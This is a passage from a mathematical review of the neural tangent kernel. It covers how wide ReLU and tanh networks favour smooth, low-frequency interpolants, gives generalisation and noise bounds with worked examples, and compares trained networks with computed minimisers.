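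If ζ is constant, the minimiser is the natural cubic spline. This happens, for example, if the input weight w is uniform on [−1, 1], the bias b is uniform on [−2, 2], and the data lie between −2 and 2. If w and b are independent and normal with variances σ_w² and σ_b², then

ζ(x) ∝ 1/(σ_b² + σ_w²x²)².

In this case, breakpoints far from the origin are rare and belong to neurons with small input weights. The rarity and the small weights each contribute one power of the bracket.

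To see how much the difference matters, take the points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) and treat straight lines as free. The ratio h″/ζ is then linear between data points and zero at the outer two, which gives these values at x = 0.5:

| Initial distribution | ζ(x) proportional to | Prediction at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| w uniform on [−1, 1], b uniform on [−2, 2] | constant | 0.688 |
| both normal with variance 1 | 1/(1 + x²)² | 0.658 |
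| normal, variance 1 for w and 0.1 for b | 1/(0.1 + x²)² | 0.585 |

As the breakpoints cluster more tightly at the origin, the curve bends more sharply there and its sides become straighter. Shifting the data also changes the curve's shape. In the second case, moving the three points to x = 2, 3 and 4 gives halfway values of 0.80 and 0.61. A penalty of the form ∫ |ĥ(ω)|²/γ(ω) dω cannot produce this change, because shifting a function does not change |ĥ(ω)|.

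By default, PyTorch draws w and b from the same uniform distribution. For one-dimensional inputs, ζ is therefore constant only for |x| ≤ 1 and falls as 1/x⁴ beyond that. The penalty on curvature at x = 2 is 16 times the penalty near the origin. Many people rescale their inputs to have variance 1, which would put about a third of normally distributed data outside the range where ζ is constant.

Jin and Montúfar also show how to obtain any ζ that has a finite integral by drawing the breakpoints from a density proportional to ζ and choosing the input weights independently of them. Someone who expects a target to bend sharply in one region could place more breakpoints there.

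Williams and colleagues had already published a similar theorem for networks that train only their output weights from zero. Their formula divides h″² by the breakpoint density without the factor r². Jin and Montúfar attribute the discrepancy to a typo in the earlier calculation, and the kink argument supports their correction. The two formulas agree for the uniform distribution in the table. For the normal distribution with equal variances, however, the corrected formula penalises curvature 25 times as heavily at x = 2 as at x = 0, while the original penalises it only 5 times as heavily.

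### When the other parameters also matter

If the output weights start at ordinary size, moving the breakpoints matters too. Williams and colleagues describe the resulting penalty as a choice among ways of splitting h into parts. One part pays for its curvature, as above. A second part, produced by changing the biases, pays ∫ h₂′²/(⟨a²⟩p) dx for its slope, and a third part comes from the steps added by changing the input weights. The network's penalty is the cost of the cheapest split. (The published formula multiplies the slope penalty by ⟨a²⟩ instead of dividing by it. Division must be correct, because larger output weights make steps cheaper.)

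This agrees with the Fourier result when the breakpoints are evenly spread. If we split a wave of unit power between two parts with penalty weights 1/γ₁ and 1/γ₂, the smallest total penalty is 1/(γ₁ + γ₂), so minimising over splits has the same effect as adding the learning speeds.

With d inputs, a neuron switches on along a hyperplane v·x = c instead of at a point. Jin and Montúfar's penalty is computed by multiplying the Fourier transform of h by ‖ω‖^(d+1), integrating the resulting function over each hyperplane, squaring the integral and dividing it by a weight ζ(v, c). This weight is again the density of neurons multiplied by their mean squared input weight. If ζ is constant, squaring gives a factor of ‖ω‖^(2d+2), and the change to polar coordinates divides this by ‖ω‖^(d−1). The resulting factor is ‖ω‖^(d+3), as in the Fourier derivation for networks that train only their output weights.

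Normally distributed initial weights and biases distort this penalty much more in high dimensions. If the bias and each input weight have equal variance, the penalty at distance c from the origin grows as (1 + c²)^((d+3)/2), where d is the number of inputs. At a distance of 1, it is 4 times the penalty at the origin for one input and about 90 times for ten inputs.

### Data on a sphere

Researchers often scale every input vector to length 1, which places the data on a sphere. If the input weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the kernel between two inputs depends only on the angle θ between them. For evenly spread data, the functions with a single learning speed are then the spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of waves. The degree k of a harmonic measures how rapidly it varies. On a circle, the harmonics of degree k are sin kφ and cos kφ, where φ is the angle that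 gives a point's position.

The circle is simple enough to work out by hand. Take a two-layer ReLU network without biases, with normal input weights and output weights of variance 1. Its kernel is proportional to

sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ, for θ between 0 and π.

Integrating this against cos kθ gives learning speeds proportional to (k² + 3)/(k² − 1)² for even k and zero for odd k above 1. The zeros arise because σ(z) = (z + |z|)/2, where |z| is the same for x and −x and z is linear in x, so the network cannot represent sin 3θ at any width. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, identified this gap and showed that a trainable bias closes it. A bias that starts at zero adds π − θ to the kernel, which gives odd frequencies from 3 upwards a speed of 1/k² on the same scale. The speeds for k = 2 to 5 are then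 0.78, 0.11, 0.084 and 0.04.

Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, found that for inputs of any dimension d, the nonzero eigenvalues fall as k^(−d). This agrees with the rate ‖ω‖^(−d−1) derived earlier, because a sphere in d-dimensional space is a surface of dimension d − 1, and replacing d with d − 1 in the earlier exponent gives k^(−d). Both rates arise because the kernel falls in proportion to the distance between x and x′ when they are close together.

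The power law describes only degrees much larger than d. For lower degrees, counting harmonics gives a more useful bound. The eigenvalues, counted with multiplicity, add up to K(x, x), and all harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue. With 100 input dimensions there are 171,600 independent harmonics of degree 3, so their eigenvalue is at most K(x, x)/171,600. A general cubic target on this sphere is therefore slow to learn despite its low degree.

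These results describe the kernel at infinite width. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2021) extends them to two-layer ReLU networks of finite width. Given enough neurons and samples, the error along each group of harmonics shrinks at the rate set by that group's eigenvalue.

### The Laplace kernel

The Laplace kernel, e^(−c‖x − x′‖), which predates the NTK, also falls in proportion to distance near x = x′, so its eigenvalues on the sphere fall at the same rate as the NTK's. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020) compared the two kernels in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*. Chen and Xu (2020) proved in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* that a deep ReLU network's NTK and the Laplace kernel define the same space of functions on the sphere. In the kernel regime, extra layers therefore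 do not change which functions on the sphere have finite energy.

Two kernels that share a function space assign finite energy to the same targets, but they can make different predictions because the interpolant depends on the exact eigenvalues. In one dimension, the Laplace kernel e^(−|x − x′|) and the pure straight-line case of the ReLU network both have learning speeds that fall as 1/ω². On the three-point example, however, the network predicts 0.5 halfway up the peak, while the Laplace kernel predicts 0.443 because it also penalises the size of the function.

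### Biases that start at zero

For inputs on a line, a network needs widely spread biases for its kernel to have a simple form, but for inputs on a sphere it does not. If all biases start at zero on a line, every breakpoint is at the origin, and the network's gradient with respect to each parameter is a straight line on one side of the origin and zero on the other. Training in the kernel regime can therefore only produce one straight line for x > 0 and another for x < 0. Each has only a slope and an intercept to adjust, so the network cannot fit three points on the same side unless they are collinear.

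The kernel matrix K(X, X) is not invertible for such data, however wide the network is. A real network can still fit the points by moving its breakpoints a finite distance, but it is then no longer in the kernel regime.

### Uneven data

Even if the kernel depends only on x − x′, waves have fixed learning speeds only if the data are evenly spread. Suppose that there are many data points, with density q(x), and consider the straight-line case, in which G(x) = −B|x|/2 apart from constants and lines. An error pattern u that decays at a single rate λ satisfies

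λu(x) = ∫ G(x − x′) q(x′) u(x′) dx′.

Differentiating twice gives λu″ = −Bq(x)u. Near x, the pattern oscillates with local frequency √(Bq(x)/λ), so it varies faster where the data are denser. At any given time, training resolves frequencies twice as high in a region with four times the density.

Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) studied this effect for data on a sphere in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*. They found that learning a harmonic of degree k near a point x takes time of order k^d/q(x). For the circle, d is 2, which gives k²/q(x), in agreement with the calculation above. A network can therefore fit a high frequency in a dense region before a lower one in a sparse region.

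Uneven data density changes the order of learning but not the energy. For a given set of training points, the least-energy interpolant is the same whether or not each wave decays at its own rate during training.

### Bounded intervals

A boundary also mixes frequencies. Macià and Nakamura (2026), in *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases*, study a continuous ReLU model on the interval from 0 to 1. Its fixed breakpoints fill the interval evenly. Training adjusts the output weights and an added straight line. The loss covers the whole interval, so sampling has no effect.

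A function u decays at a single rate λ in this model if λu⁗ = u, with the boundary conditions

u‴(0) + u(0) = 0, u″(0) = u′(0), u″(1) = 0, u‴(1) = 0.

The same equations describe the vibrations of an elastic beam with a free right end and a left end held by springs. Away from the ends, the rapidly varying solutions are close to sine waves. Near each end they also contain an exponential term, which falls to 0.2% of its size at the end within one wavelength. The corresponding penalty is ∫ h″² dx + h(0)² + h′(0)², where the last two terms penalise the added straight line.

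Macià and Nakamura show that the eigenvalues fall as 1/j⁴, where j indexes the solutions. So after n steps, training has resolved frequencies up to order n^(1/4), and doubling the highest frequency takes 16 times as many steps. This matches the 1/ω⁴ speed at which a ReLU network learns frequency ω when it trains only its output weights, although the patterns are no longer pure waves.

They also analyse a similar model on the whole line, with the activation e^(−|x|) instead of ReLU. With step size ε, each step multiplies the error at frequency ω by

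1 − 8ε/(1 + ω²)².

Every wave now decays independently, at a rate that again falls as 1/ω⁴ at high frequencies. With a boundary, the order of learning is similar, but a pure wave in the target generally contributes to several patterns that decay at different rates.

### When low frequencies do not come first

In the examples so far, learning speeds fall with frequency because of the shape of a ReLU neuron or a similar feature. Other features can reverse the order. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint I*, build functions on a circle from Gaussian bumps of width h and train the positions of the bumps. If the bumps start out evenly spread, the linearised learning speed at frequency k is proportional to

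k² e^(−h²k²/2).

Moving a bump changes the output in proportion to the bump's derivative. Differentiating multiplies the transform by k in each of the two gradients, which gives the factor k². Moving a ReLU breakpoint adds the same factor, but it only changes the ramp's 1/ω⁴ to 1/ω², which still falls with frequency. A narrow bump has nearly equal power at all low frequencies, so the extra factor makes the speed rise with frequency there.

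For h = 0.2, E and colleagues trained the model on a target with components at frequencies 1 and 5, and it learned frequency 5 first. Their formula predicts that it learns frequency 5 about 15 times faster than frequency 1. They say the speed stops rising at k = 5, but their formula peaks near k = 7. For h = 1, the formula peaks at about k = 1.4, and in their experiment with frequencies 1 and 3, the model learned frequency 1 first.

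The reversed order would also affect the final function. If the linearised speeds held throughout training on a finite sample, the energy would weight power at frequency 1 about 15 times as heavily as power at frequency 5. When either wave could fit the data, the model would therefore tend to use the one at frequency 5.

Wang and Gu found a case where all frequencies are learned at the same rate. They trained sums of the waves e^(ik·x), all scaled to the same size, on a target over a complete periodic box. With a step size of 0.01, every step multiplied the error at every frequency by 0.99. In the kernel regime, multiplying a wave by s makes the model learn it s² times as fast, so scaling up the high-frequency waves could make the model learn them first.

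In one dimension, Wang and Gu's model contains the frequencies from −20 to 20 and learns them all at the same speed. Five of them (−15, −7, 1, 9 and 17) take the same values at the eight points where sin x was sampled. If the model were trained on these samples starting from zero, each of the five would get one fifth of the amplitude. With speeds that fall as 1/k², frequency 1 would get 95%.

Limited capacity, mentioned earlier, can also make a frequency seem slow. For a target consisting of one wave, Wang and Gu prove that the output's component at that frequency, as a fraction of the target's, is

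capacity × (1 − remaining error).

Capacity is the share of the wave's power that the model can represent, and the remaining error is the fraction of that share it has not yet learned. If the capacity is 5%, the output never exceeds 5% of the target at that frequency, however fast or long the model trains. A larger set of features can raise this limit. For ReLU networks without biases on the circle, the capacity for sin 3θ is zero.

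They observed this limit with 12 polynomials on the interval from −1 to 1 and the target |x|^(−0.3). After 2,000 steps, the output reproduced a share of the target that was on average 4.1 times as large in the low-frequency band as in the high-frequency band. Their theorem bounds the high-frequency share at all times, including after convergence, so such a gap alone does not show slow learning.

To compare learning times, Wang and Gu therefore measure only the error that the model can remove. A wave generally has no single learning speed, so they compare averages over the patterns it contains. Their simplest guarantee that one wave reaches a remaining error of 1% later than another requires the first wave's mean speed to be less than about 11% of the second's harmonic mean speed. The harmonic mean gives slow patterns extra weight. The condition applies whichever wave has the higher frequency.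 When both waves are in the same target, the order in which they are learned can also depend on their amplitudes, because each wave affects the other's error.

### Similarity between examples in deep networks

For images and other inputs with many components, describing learning by patterns across the training examples is often more practical than describing it by waves in the input space. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) does this for very deep networks with activations such as tanh and sine. It takes the width to infinity first and then the depth, and sets the variances of the weights and biases to a critical point where differences between inputs survive through all layers.

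They prove that in this limit the NTK is proportional to the correlation matrix of the network's outputs before training. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between the output vectors for two examples. Training therefore fits the matrix's leading eigenvectors fastest. These are the principal components of the outputs after scaling each output vector to length 1, without subtracting the mean.

The output correlation of two examples is a fixed function of their input correlation. If this function is close to linear over the dataset, the favoured patterns are close to the principal components of the scaled inputs. A target that separates two large groups of similar images would then be easy to learn, while one that gives different values to nearly identical images would be hard, for the same reason that high frequencies are hard to learn on a line.

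### A quadratic penalty in other units

In each of these settings the kernel is fixed, so training a network that starts from zero minimises the quadratic penalty ‖h‖²_K. The prediction is therefore linear in the training outputs, so adding two sets of outputs at the same inputs adds the two predictions. Networks outside the kernel regime can have penalties for which this linearity fails.

For ReLU networks with enough spread in their breakpoints, the penalty also favours smooth functions, whether smoothness is measured by curvature, frequency or degree on a sphere. This preference comes from the features and their scaling. Gradient descent on a fixed kernel does not by itself favour low frequencies, as the examples of the Gaussian bumps and equally scaled waves show.

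The penalty weights each Fourier frequency separately only if the kernel depends on x − x′ alone. This is true however the data are spaced.

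## Statistical theory: when the prediction is close to the target

The minimisation theorem holds for any target, so we need a further assumption to show that the trained network predicts well between the data points. We usually assume that the target's weighted energy is small.

### An error bound from the target's energy

Suppose the network's initial output is zero, the training outputs contain no noise, and the training and test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. For simplicity, suppose also that the functions have period 2π in each input coordinate, so that only integer frequency vectors k occur. The energy is then E(h) = Σ |h_k|²/γ(k), where h_k is the Fourier coefficient of h at k. Let S be the sum of γ(k) over all k.

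Because the target is itself an interpolant, the Pythagorean identity from the proof of the minimisation theorem applies to it. The error u = f∞ − f* of the trained function f∞ therefore satisfies

E(u) = E(f*) − E(f∞) ≤ E(f*).

So u lies in the set H of all functions with energy at most E(f*), and this set does not depend on the training data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no function in H is larger anywhere than

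b = √(S · E(f*)).

The next step uses the Rademacher complexity of H, which measures how well the functions in H can match random signs. Toss a fair coin for each training input to get a sign τᵢ of +1 or −1. Then

Rad(H) = (1/n) E_τ [max over h in H of Σᵢ τᵢ h(xᵢ)].

A set with only one function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. A set that can produce every pattern of ±1 at the n points has complexity at least 1, and the values of such a function at the training points give no information about its values elsewhere.

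Bounding the energy also bounds the complexity Rad(H). Expanding h in frequencies gives Σᵢ τᵢh(xᵢ) = Σ_k h_k T_k, where T_k = Σᵢ τᵢ e^(ik·xᵢ). By Cauchy–Schwarz, this sum is at most √E(f*) · √(Σ_k γ(k)|T_k|²). The average of |T_k|² over the coin tosses is n, because the cross terms average to zero. Therefore Rad(H) ≤ b/√n.

We need the squared error, however, so we need the complexity of the functions h². For values between −b and b, squaring stretches differences by a factor of at most 2b, and a standard lemma says that the complexity grows by at most the same factor. The squares therefore have complexity of at most 2b²/√n. A standard theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average of any function in a set exceeds its average over the sample by at most twice the complexity plus 4c√(2 log(4/δ)/n), where c is the largest value the functions can take. Here c = b²,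 and the average of u² over the sample is zero. The result is

E_x[(f∞(x) − f*(x))²] ≤ (S · E(f*)/√n) · (4 + 4√(2 log(4/δ))).

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues gave a bound of the same form, with an unspecified constant that depends on γ. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. If the network starts from a nonzero output, E(f* − h_ini) replaces E(f*).

For ReLU networks, γ is infinite at k = 0, so S omits that term and the constant part of u must be bounded separately. Since u is zero at the training points, its constant part is at most b, and the bound holds with 2b in place of b.

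### The power of the norm

Multiplying the target by 10 also multiplies the trained function by 10, because the trained function is linear in the training outputs. The squared error and the energy E(f*) both grow by a factor of 100, so the bound above scales correctly.

Earlier versions of the bound fail this check. Zhang and colleagues in 2019 and Luo and colleagues in 2020 bounded the squared error by the first power of the norm, √E(f*), which grows only by a factor of 10 when the target is multiplied by 10. The 2022 journal version still has the first power. Such a bound cannot hold for all targets because, unless the error is exactly zero, multiplying the target by a large enough number makes the squared error exceed the bound.

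The last step of the proof mistakenly uses the complexity of the functions themselves, where the theorem requires the complexity of their squared errors. The first-power bound still follows from the corrected bound if b is at most 1/2.

For networks in which constants carry no penalty, these papers also add a term for the largest absolute value of the target. This term is unnecessary because adding a constant to the target adds the same constant to the trained function and leaves the error unchanged.

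### How loose the bound is

The bound is far from tight. For δ = 0.05, the bracket is about 15.8. Since u² never exceeds b², the bound is informative only if n is larger than about 250.

For the target sin 2x on the circle with γ(k) = 1/k², the bound requires about seven billion random samples to guarantee, with 95% probability, a squared error of at most 1% of the target's mean square. In this case the interpolant joins neighbouring points by straight lines, so we can calculate the error directly. About 40 random points are enough to reach 1% on average, and 12 are enough if they are evenly spaced.

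The rate is also pessimistic for smooth targets. With straight lines, the squared error falls as 1/n⁴ once the points are dense enough, much faster than 1/√n. The bound shows that energy can control the error, but it is of little use for predicting its size.

### Twenty points on a circle

For N evenly spaced points, the calculation from the eight-point example works at any frequency. Take the target sin vx and 20 points. For whole numbers j, the frequencies v + 20j are v and its aliases, so the true frequency gets the share

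γ(v) / Σⱼ γ(v + 20j).

For γ(k) = 1/k², the sum has a closed form, which gives a share of (sin θ/θ)² with θ = πv/20. In the table, energies are multiples of the energy of sin x, and errors are fractions of the target's mean square, so always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Frequency v | Target's energy | Trained function's energy | Share of v | Strongest alias and its share | Squared error |
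|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.97 | −18: 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 64 | 36.7 | 0.57 | −12: 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 144 | 36.7 | 0.25 | −8: 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 18 | 324 | 3.9 | 0.01 | −2: 0.97 | 1.91 |

The training fit is perfect in all four cases. For v = 12, the output is mostly the alias −8, which has less than half the target's energy. For v = 18, the output is close to −sin 2x, and the error is almost twice that of predicting zero.

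Whether a frequency counts as low depends on the number of samples. With 200 points instead of 20, the error for v = 12 falls to about 0.0002.

Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, derived the exact error for this setting and any speed profile. If p_k is the share of frequency k, the relative squared error for a target of frequency v is

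1 − 2p_v + Σ_k p_k²,

where the sum runs over v and its aliases. (Their formula for one part of this error contains an extra factor 1/N. With that factor, the parts no longer add up to the error of the interpolant.)

### What the assumption requires

The 2021 paper says that a low-frequency dominant target is "likely" to be well approximated. The energy bound makes this precise in only one direction, since a small energy guarantees a small error for large n, but a large energy does not imply a large error. An upper bound therefore cannot explain why networks fail on the parity function, whose power lies at high frequencies, although Luo and colleagues say that theirs does. Explaining that failure requires a calculation like the one in the table.

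A target can have infinite energy and still be predicted with small error. One example is a square wave that jumps between −1 and 1. Its Fourier coefficients fall as 1/k, so with γ(k) = 1/k² every odd frequency contributes the same amount to the energy, and the total is infinite. Yet straight-line interpolation is wrong only in the two gaps between sample points that contain the jumps. If each jump lies midway between sample points, the squared error is 2/(3N) of the target's mean square, or about 3% for 20 points.

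A small ripple has a similar effect. The target sin x + 0.1 sin 101x has 99% of its power at frequency 1, but its energy is 103 times that of sin x. With 20 points, the error is still only 1.8% of the target's mean square. About half of the error arises because the output almost entirely lacks the ripple. Most of the rest arises because the ripple's values at the data points raise the amplitude of sin x in the output by 9%.

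For evenly spaced samples, the error depends mainly on how much of the target's power lies at frequencies too high for the sample to resolve. The energy overstates the effect of this power on the error, because it multiplies the power by a weight that grows without limit with frequency.

The assumption becomes stricter as the input dimension d grows. For a ReLU network that trains all its parameters, the weight in the energy grows as ‖ω‖^(d+1). A target with finite energy must therefore have about (d + 1)/2 square-integrable derivatives, which is 1 for d = 1 and 5.5 for d = 10.

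A function with a jump has infinite energy in every dimension. With two or more inputs, so does a function with a crease along a line or plane, such as max(0, x₁), which a single ReLU neuron computes exactly. In the kernel regime, the network can only approximate such a function by making small changes to a great many neurons, none of which has to lie along the crease.

### Noisy labels

Training outputs often contain errors. Suppose yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where the ξᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance σ². The interpolant depends linearly on the outputs, so the trained function is the interpolant of the clean values f*(xᵢ) plus the interpolant of the noise ξᵢ.

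Noise of this kind is not low-frequency dominant, because neighbouring values are unrelated. On the circle with γ(k) = 1/k², the interpolant of the noise has on average N²σ²/π² times the energy of sin x. For σ = 1, this factor is about 41 for 20 points and 100,000 for 1,000 points. The energy grows faster than √n, so the error bound gets worse with more data.

The actual error stays bounded here but does not fall to zero. Between two data points, a straight line averages two independent noise values with weights 1 − t and t. The variance is σ²((1 − t)² + t²), and its average over the gap is 2σ²/3. This average is the same for any number of points, evenly or randomly spaced. The exact formula of Beaglehole and colleagues gives the same value for even spacing.

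With γ(k) = 1/k⁴, the interpolant is a cubic spline, and the same formula gives about 0.87σ² for many evenly spaced points, so the smoother interpolant retains more of the noise here. A ReLU network with both terms in γ moves from the higher value to the lower one as the data become denser, because more of the noise lies above the crossover frequency, where the network joins points by nearly straight lines. This agrees with a 2023 result, reported in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), that interpolation with the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network is approximately linear for one-dimensional data.

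A method is consistent if its error goes to zero as the number of samples grows. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that interpolation with the Laplace kernel e^(−c‖x − x′‖) is not consistent in any fixed odd dimension. They assume random inputs in a ball, a smooth nonzero target, and noise of +1 or −1. With probability close to 1, the squared error stays above a positive constant, even if one chooses the width c after seeing the data. The result is relevant here because this kernel's energy grows with frequency at the same rate as a ReLU network's.

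The proof treats wide and narrow kernels separately. The typical distance between neighbouring points is of order n^(−1/d). If the kernel is at least about that wide, the interpolant is smooth on this scale, so it stays wrong in a small ball around each noisy point. The roughly n balls each have volume of order 1/n, so their total volume does not shrink as n grows. If the kernel is much narrower, the output falls towards zero between the points and misses the target.

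Beaglehole and colleagues extended the result to many kernels that depend only on x − x′, including the Gaussian, when the data points lie on a regular grid. They illustrate the same dilemma with ten noisy samples of cos x. A wide Laplace kernel nearly joins the points with straight lines, a very narrow one predicts almost zero between them, and an intermediate width does not recover the cosine either.

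The strongest of these results applies to more than the exact minimiser. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) considers any function that fits noisy data and whose Sobolev norm of order s is at most F times the smallest possible. If d/2 < s < 3d/4, the function's squared error stays above a constant times F^(−2d/(2s−d)), however large n is.

This matters for ReLU networks because their kernel norm is equivalent to a Sobolev norm of order s = (d + 1)/2, as an earlier section described. The theorem therefore does not depend on the approximate frequency formula. The order lies in the required range when d is at least 3, but Karhadkar and colleagues define the norm through whole numbers of derivatives, so this application covers only odd d. According to Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, Buchholz had already proved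 inconsistency for exact minimisers in the same range of orders and in every fixed dimension.

For s = (d + 1)/2, the constant falls as F^(−2d). In three dimensions, doubling the allowed norm divides the guaranteed minimum error by 64, so rougher interpolants could fit noise with a smaller prediction error without contradicting the theorem.

Beaglehole and colleagues construct such an interpolant by adding a narrow spike to the kernel. Suppose a low frequency has speed γ, and the spike gives J of its high-frequency aliases a speed of λ/J each. After training, the low frequency has the share γ/(γ + λ), and the aliases together have λ/(γ + λ). But the total power of the aliases is (λ/(γ + λ))²/J, which vanishes as J grows. The output still passes through every data point, but between the points it is close to the output of ridge regression with penalty λ.

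In low dimensions, the power-law speeds of a ReLU network instead leave most of the noise in the few lowest aliases, so one has to stop training early or add a ridge penalty. Yang contrasts interpolation, which is inconsistent, with ridge regression, which achieves the best possible rates.

High dimension also reduces the error from noise. On a grid in d dimensions, interpolation that is linear along each axis retains (2/3)^d of the noise variance, which is 30% for three inputs and under 2% for ten. Beaglehole and colleagues find that the constants in their noise error shrink exponentially with d. But a ten-dimensional grid with only two points per axis already has 1,024 points, and a target that varies along all ten axes needs far more.

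### Average error and alignment with the kernel

Worst-case bounds say little about a typical target and a typical sample. In 2020, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan derived formulas for the average error in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*. They expand the target in the eigenfunctions of the kernel, which depend on the distribution of the inputs. Let λ_k be the eigenvalues and a_k the target's components. For interpolation from n random samples, define

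L_k = nλ_k/(nλ_k + κ),

where the number κ makes the L_k add up to n. L_k is the average fraction of component k that training recovers. The n samples thus provide a fixed total of n units of learning, and the largest eigenvalues get the most. With φ = (1/n) Σ L_k², the average squared error is

[Σ_k a_k²(1 − L_k)² + σ²φ] / (1 − φ).

The formula is exact if the values of the eigenfunctions at random inputs behave like independent Gaussian variables. They do not on the circle with γ(k) = 1/k², where the formula gives a noise error of σ² but direct calculation gives 2σ²/3. For a noiseless wave of frequency v and large n, the formula gives a relative error of 2π⁴(v/n)⁴, while straight-line interpolation between random points has an average relative error of 16π⁴(v/n)⁴. The formula has the right rate but underestimates the error by a factor of 8 because it does not account for unusually wide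 gaps between the points.

The formula also gives a more general version of the assumption about the target. *Is data-efficient learning feasible with quantum models?* (2025) summarises later work by Canatar and colleagues, who measure "task-model alignment" by a cumulative distribution C(i), the share of the target's power in the i eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. If C(i) is close to 1 for some i much smaller than n, the kernel learns the target well.

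For inputs distributed evenly on the circle, alignment and low frequency mean the same thing. The target sin 2x lies within the first 5 eigenfunctions and sin 12x within the first 25, so 20 samples are enough for sin 2x but not for sin 12x. The number of eigenfunctions learned at least as fast as the target grows quickly with the input dimension. In a ten-dimensional periodic box, a ReLU network learns 4,541 waves at least as fast as sin 2x₁, so a frequency of 2 is low in one dimension but high in ten unless there are several thousand samples.

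The same counting applies when n grows only in proportion to d. There are d linear functions of the inputs but about d²/2 quadratic ones, so the samples are enough to learn the linear part of the target but far too few to learn the rest. In this limit, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* replaces a nonlinear kernel that depends on x·x′/d with an effective linear predictor. Two random inputs are then nearly orthogonal, so the higher-degree part of the kernel is close to zero between different points but not between a point and itself. This part acts like the narrow spike described above and makes fitting the noise less harmful.

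Real inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. When they vary strongly in only a few directions, functions of those directions have much larger eigenvalues, and far fewer functions compete than the number of inputs suggests. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) finds that this unevenness strongly affects the learning curves of natural data. It approximates the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions to predict learning curves without diagonalising a large kernel matrix. The approximation matches the eigenvalues closely for wide kernels, but the true eigenfunctions of narrow kernels deviate from it, most of all at high polynomial degrees.

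## Simulations: trained networks compared with the predicted function

The theorems describe infinitely wide networks, and with two or more input dimensions the frequency formula also leaves out a term of unknown size. To test the prediction on finite networks, two groups of researchers trained wide networks on a few points, computed the least-energy interpolant for the same data and compared it with the functions the networks learned.

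### Computing the minimiser

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues computed the minimiser on a grid of frequencies, with a ridge penalty of ε = 10⁻⁶ times the energy. Luo and colleagues used 2,000 frequencies in one dimension, with a sine and a cosine for each, and solved the resulting linear equations directly.

The ridge penalty prevents the computed function from fitting the data exactly. For each eigenvalue λ of the kernel matrix built from the same waves, the function misses a fraction ε/(λ + ε) of the data's component along the corresponding eigenvector. In the one-dimensional ReLU runs of 2019, this fraction is well under 1% even for the component learned most slowly, if the points are evenly spaced.

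The grid causes two further errors. With one input, the waves repeat every 20 units, so the computed function must eventually bend back where the ideal one could continue as a straight line. For 12 points on a line of slope 1 across an interval of length 2, this moves the curve by less than 0.001 between the last two points. With two inputs, the grid stops at about five cycles per unit along each axis, which is too low to reproduce the minimiser's sharp tips at the data points. In the XOR run described below, this cut-off makes the computed values about 1% too high away from the corners. Solving the n equations of the closed form would avoid all these errors.

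The ridge penalty matters more for tanh networks because their γ falls exponentially with frequency. With input weights of size 3 and gaps of 0.2 between points, the factor e^(−πω/r) is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ at the highest frequency the points can resolve. The computed function may therefore miss fine detail in the data, although a real tanh network would also need impractically long training to fit that detail.

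### One input

The 2019 test used 12 training points, zero-output initialisation and the two ranges of initial weights described earlier. The crossover frequency ω_c was about 19 for the small weights and about 1.2 for the larger ones. With small weights, the output of a network with 500 neurons was close to the minimiser, and with 16,000 neurons the two curves almost coincided. The gap, averaged over ten trials, shrank as the width grew. With larger weights, the network also matched the minimiser, but both curves were close to straight lines between the points.

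The curves look so different because their crossover frequencies fall on opposite sides of the range of frequencies that the data can resolve. If the points were evenly spaced over [−1, 1], this range would run from ω ≈ 3, for a wave that completes one cycle across the data, to ω ≈ 17, for a wave that alternates in sign from one point to the next. The first crossover lies just above this range, so the cubic-spline term dominates over most of it. The second lies below it, so the straight-line term dominates throughout.

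If we placed the same 12 points in an interval a tenth as long, they would resolve frequencies from about 31 to 173. The first network should then connect them with nearly straight lines, as in the three-point example with narrow gaps. The 2019 runs varied the weights but not the spacing, so they did not test this prediction.

Luo and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 10,000 neurons, as did Zhang and colleagues in 2021 with 40,000. Each paper has one run in which the cubic term dominates and one in which the straight-line term dominates. In all four plots, the network's output, the computed minimiser and the corresponding spline nearly coincide. Williams and colleagues mention an earlier study in which trained networks often returned smooth functions, though that study did not connect this result with cubic splines.

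These four runs support the powers 1/ω⁴ and 1/ω² but are weak evidence for their coefficients, because the spline stays the same once the ratio of the coefficients is large or small enough. The first 2019 setting is a better test of the crossover formula. For a single raised point between two neighbours, the formula predicts that the curve reaches 0.65 of the peak's height midway between a neighbour and the peak, compared with 0.69 for the cubic spline and 0.5 for straight lines.

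Luo and colleagues also trained tanh networks with 10,000 neurons, once with r much larger than a and once with r much smaller. Both gave smooth curves that followed the computed minimiser, including between the data points. This agreement between the points is stronger evidence than the curves' smoothness, since every finite tanh network is smooth.

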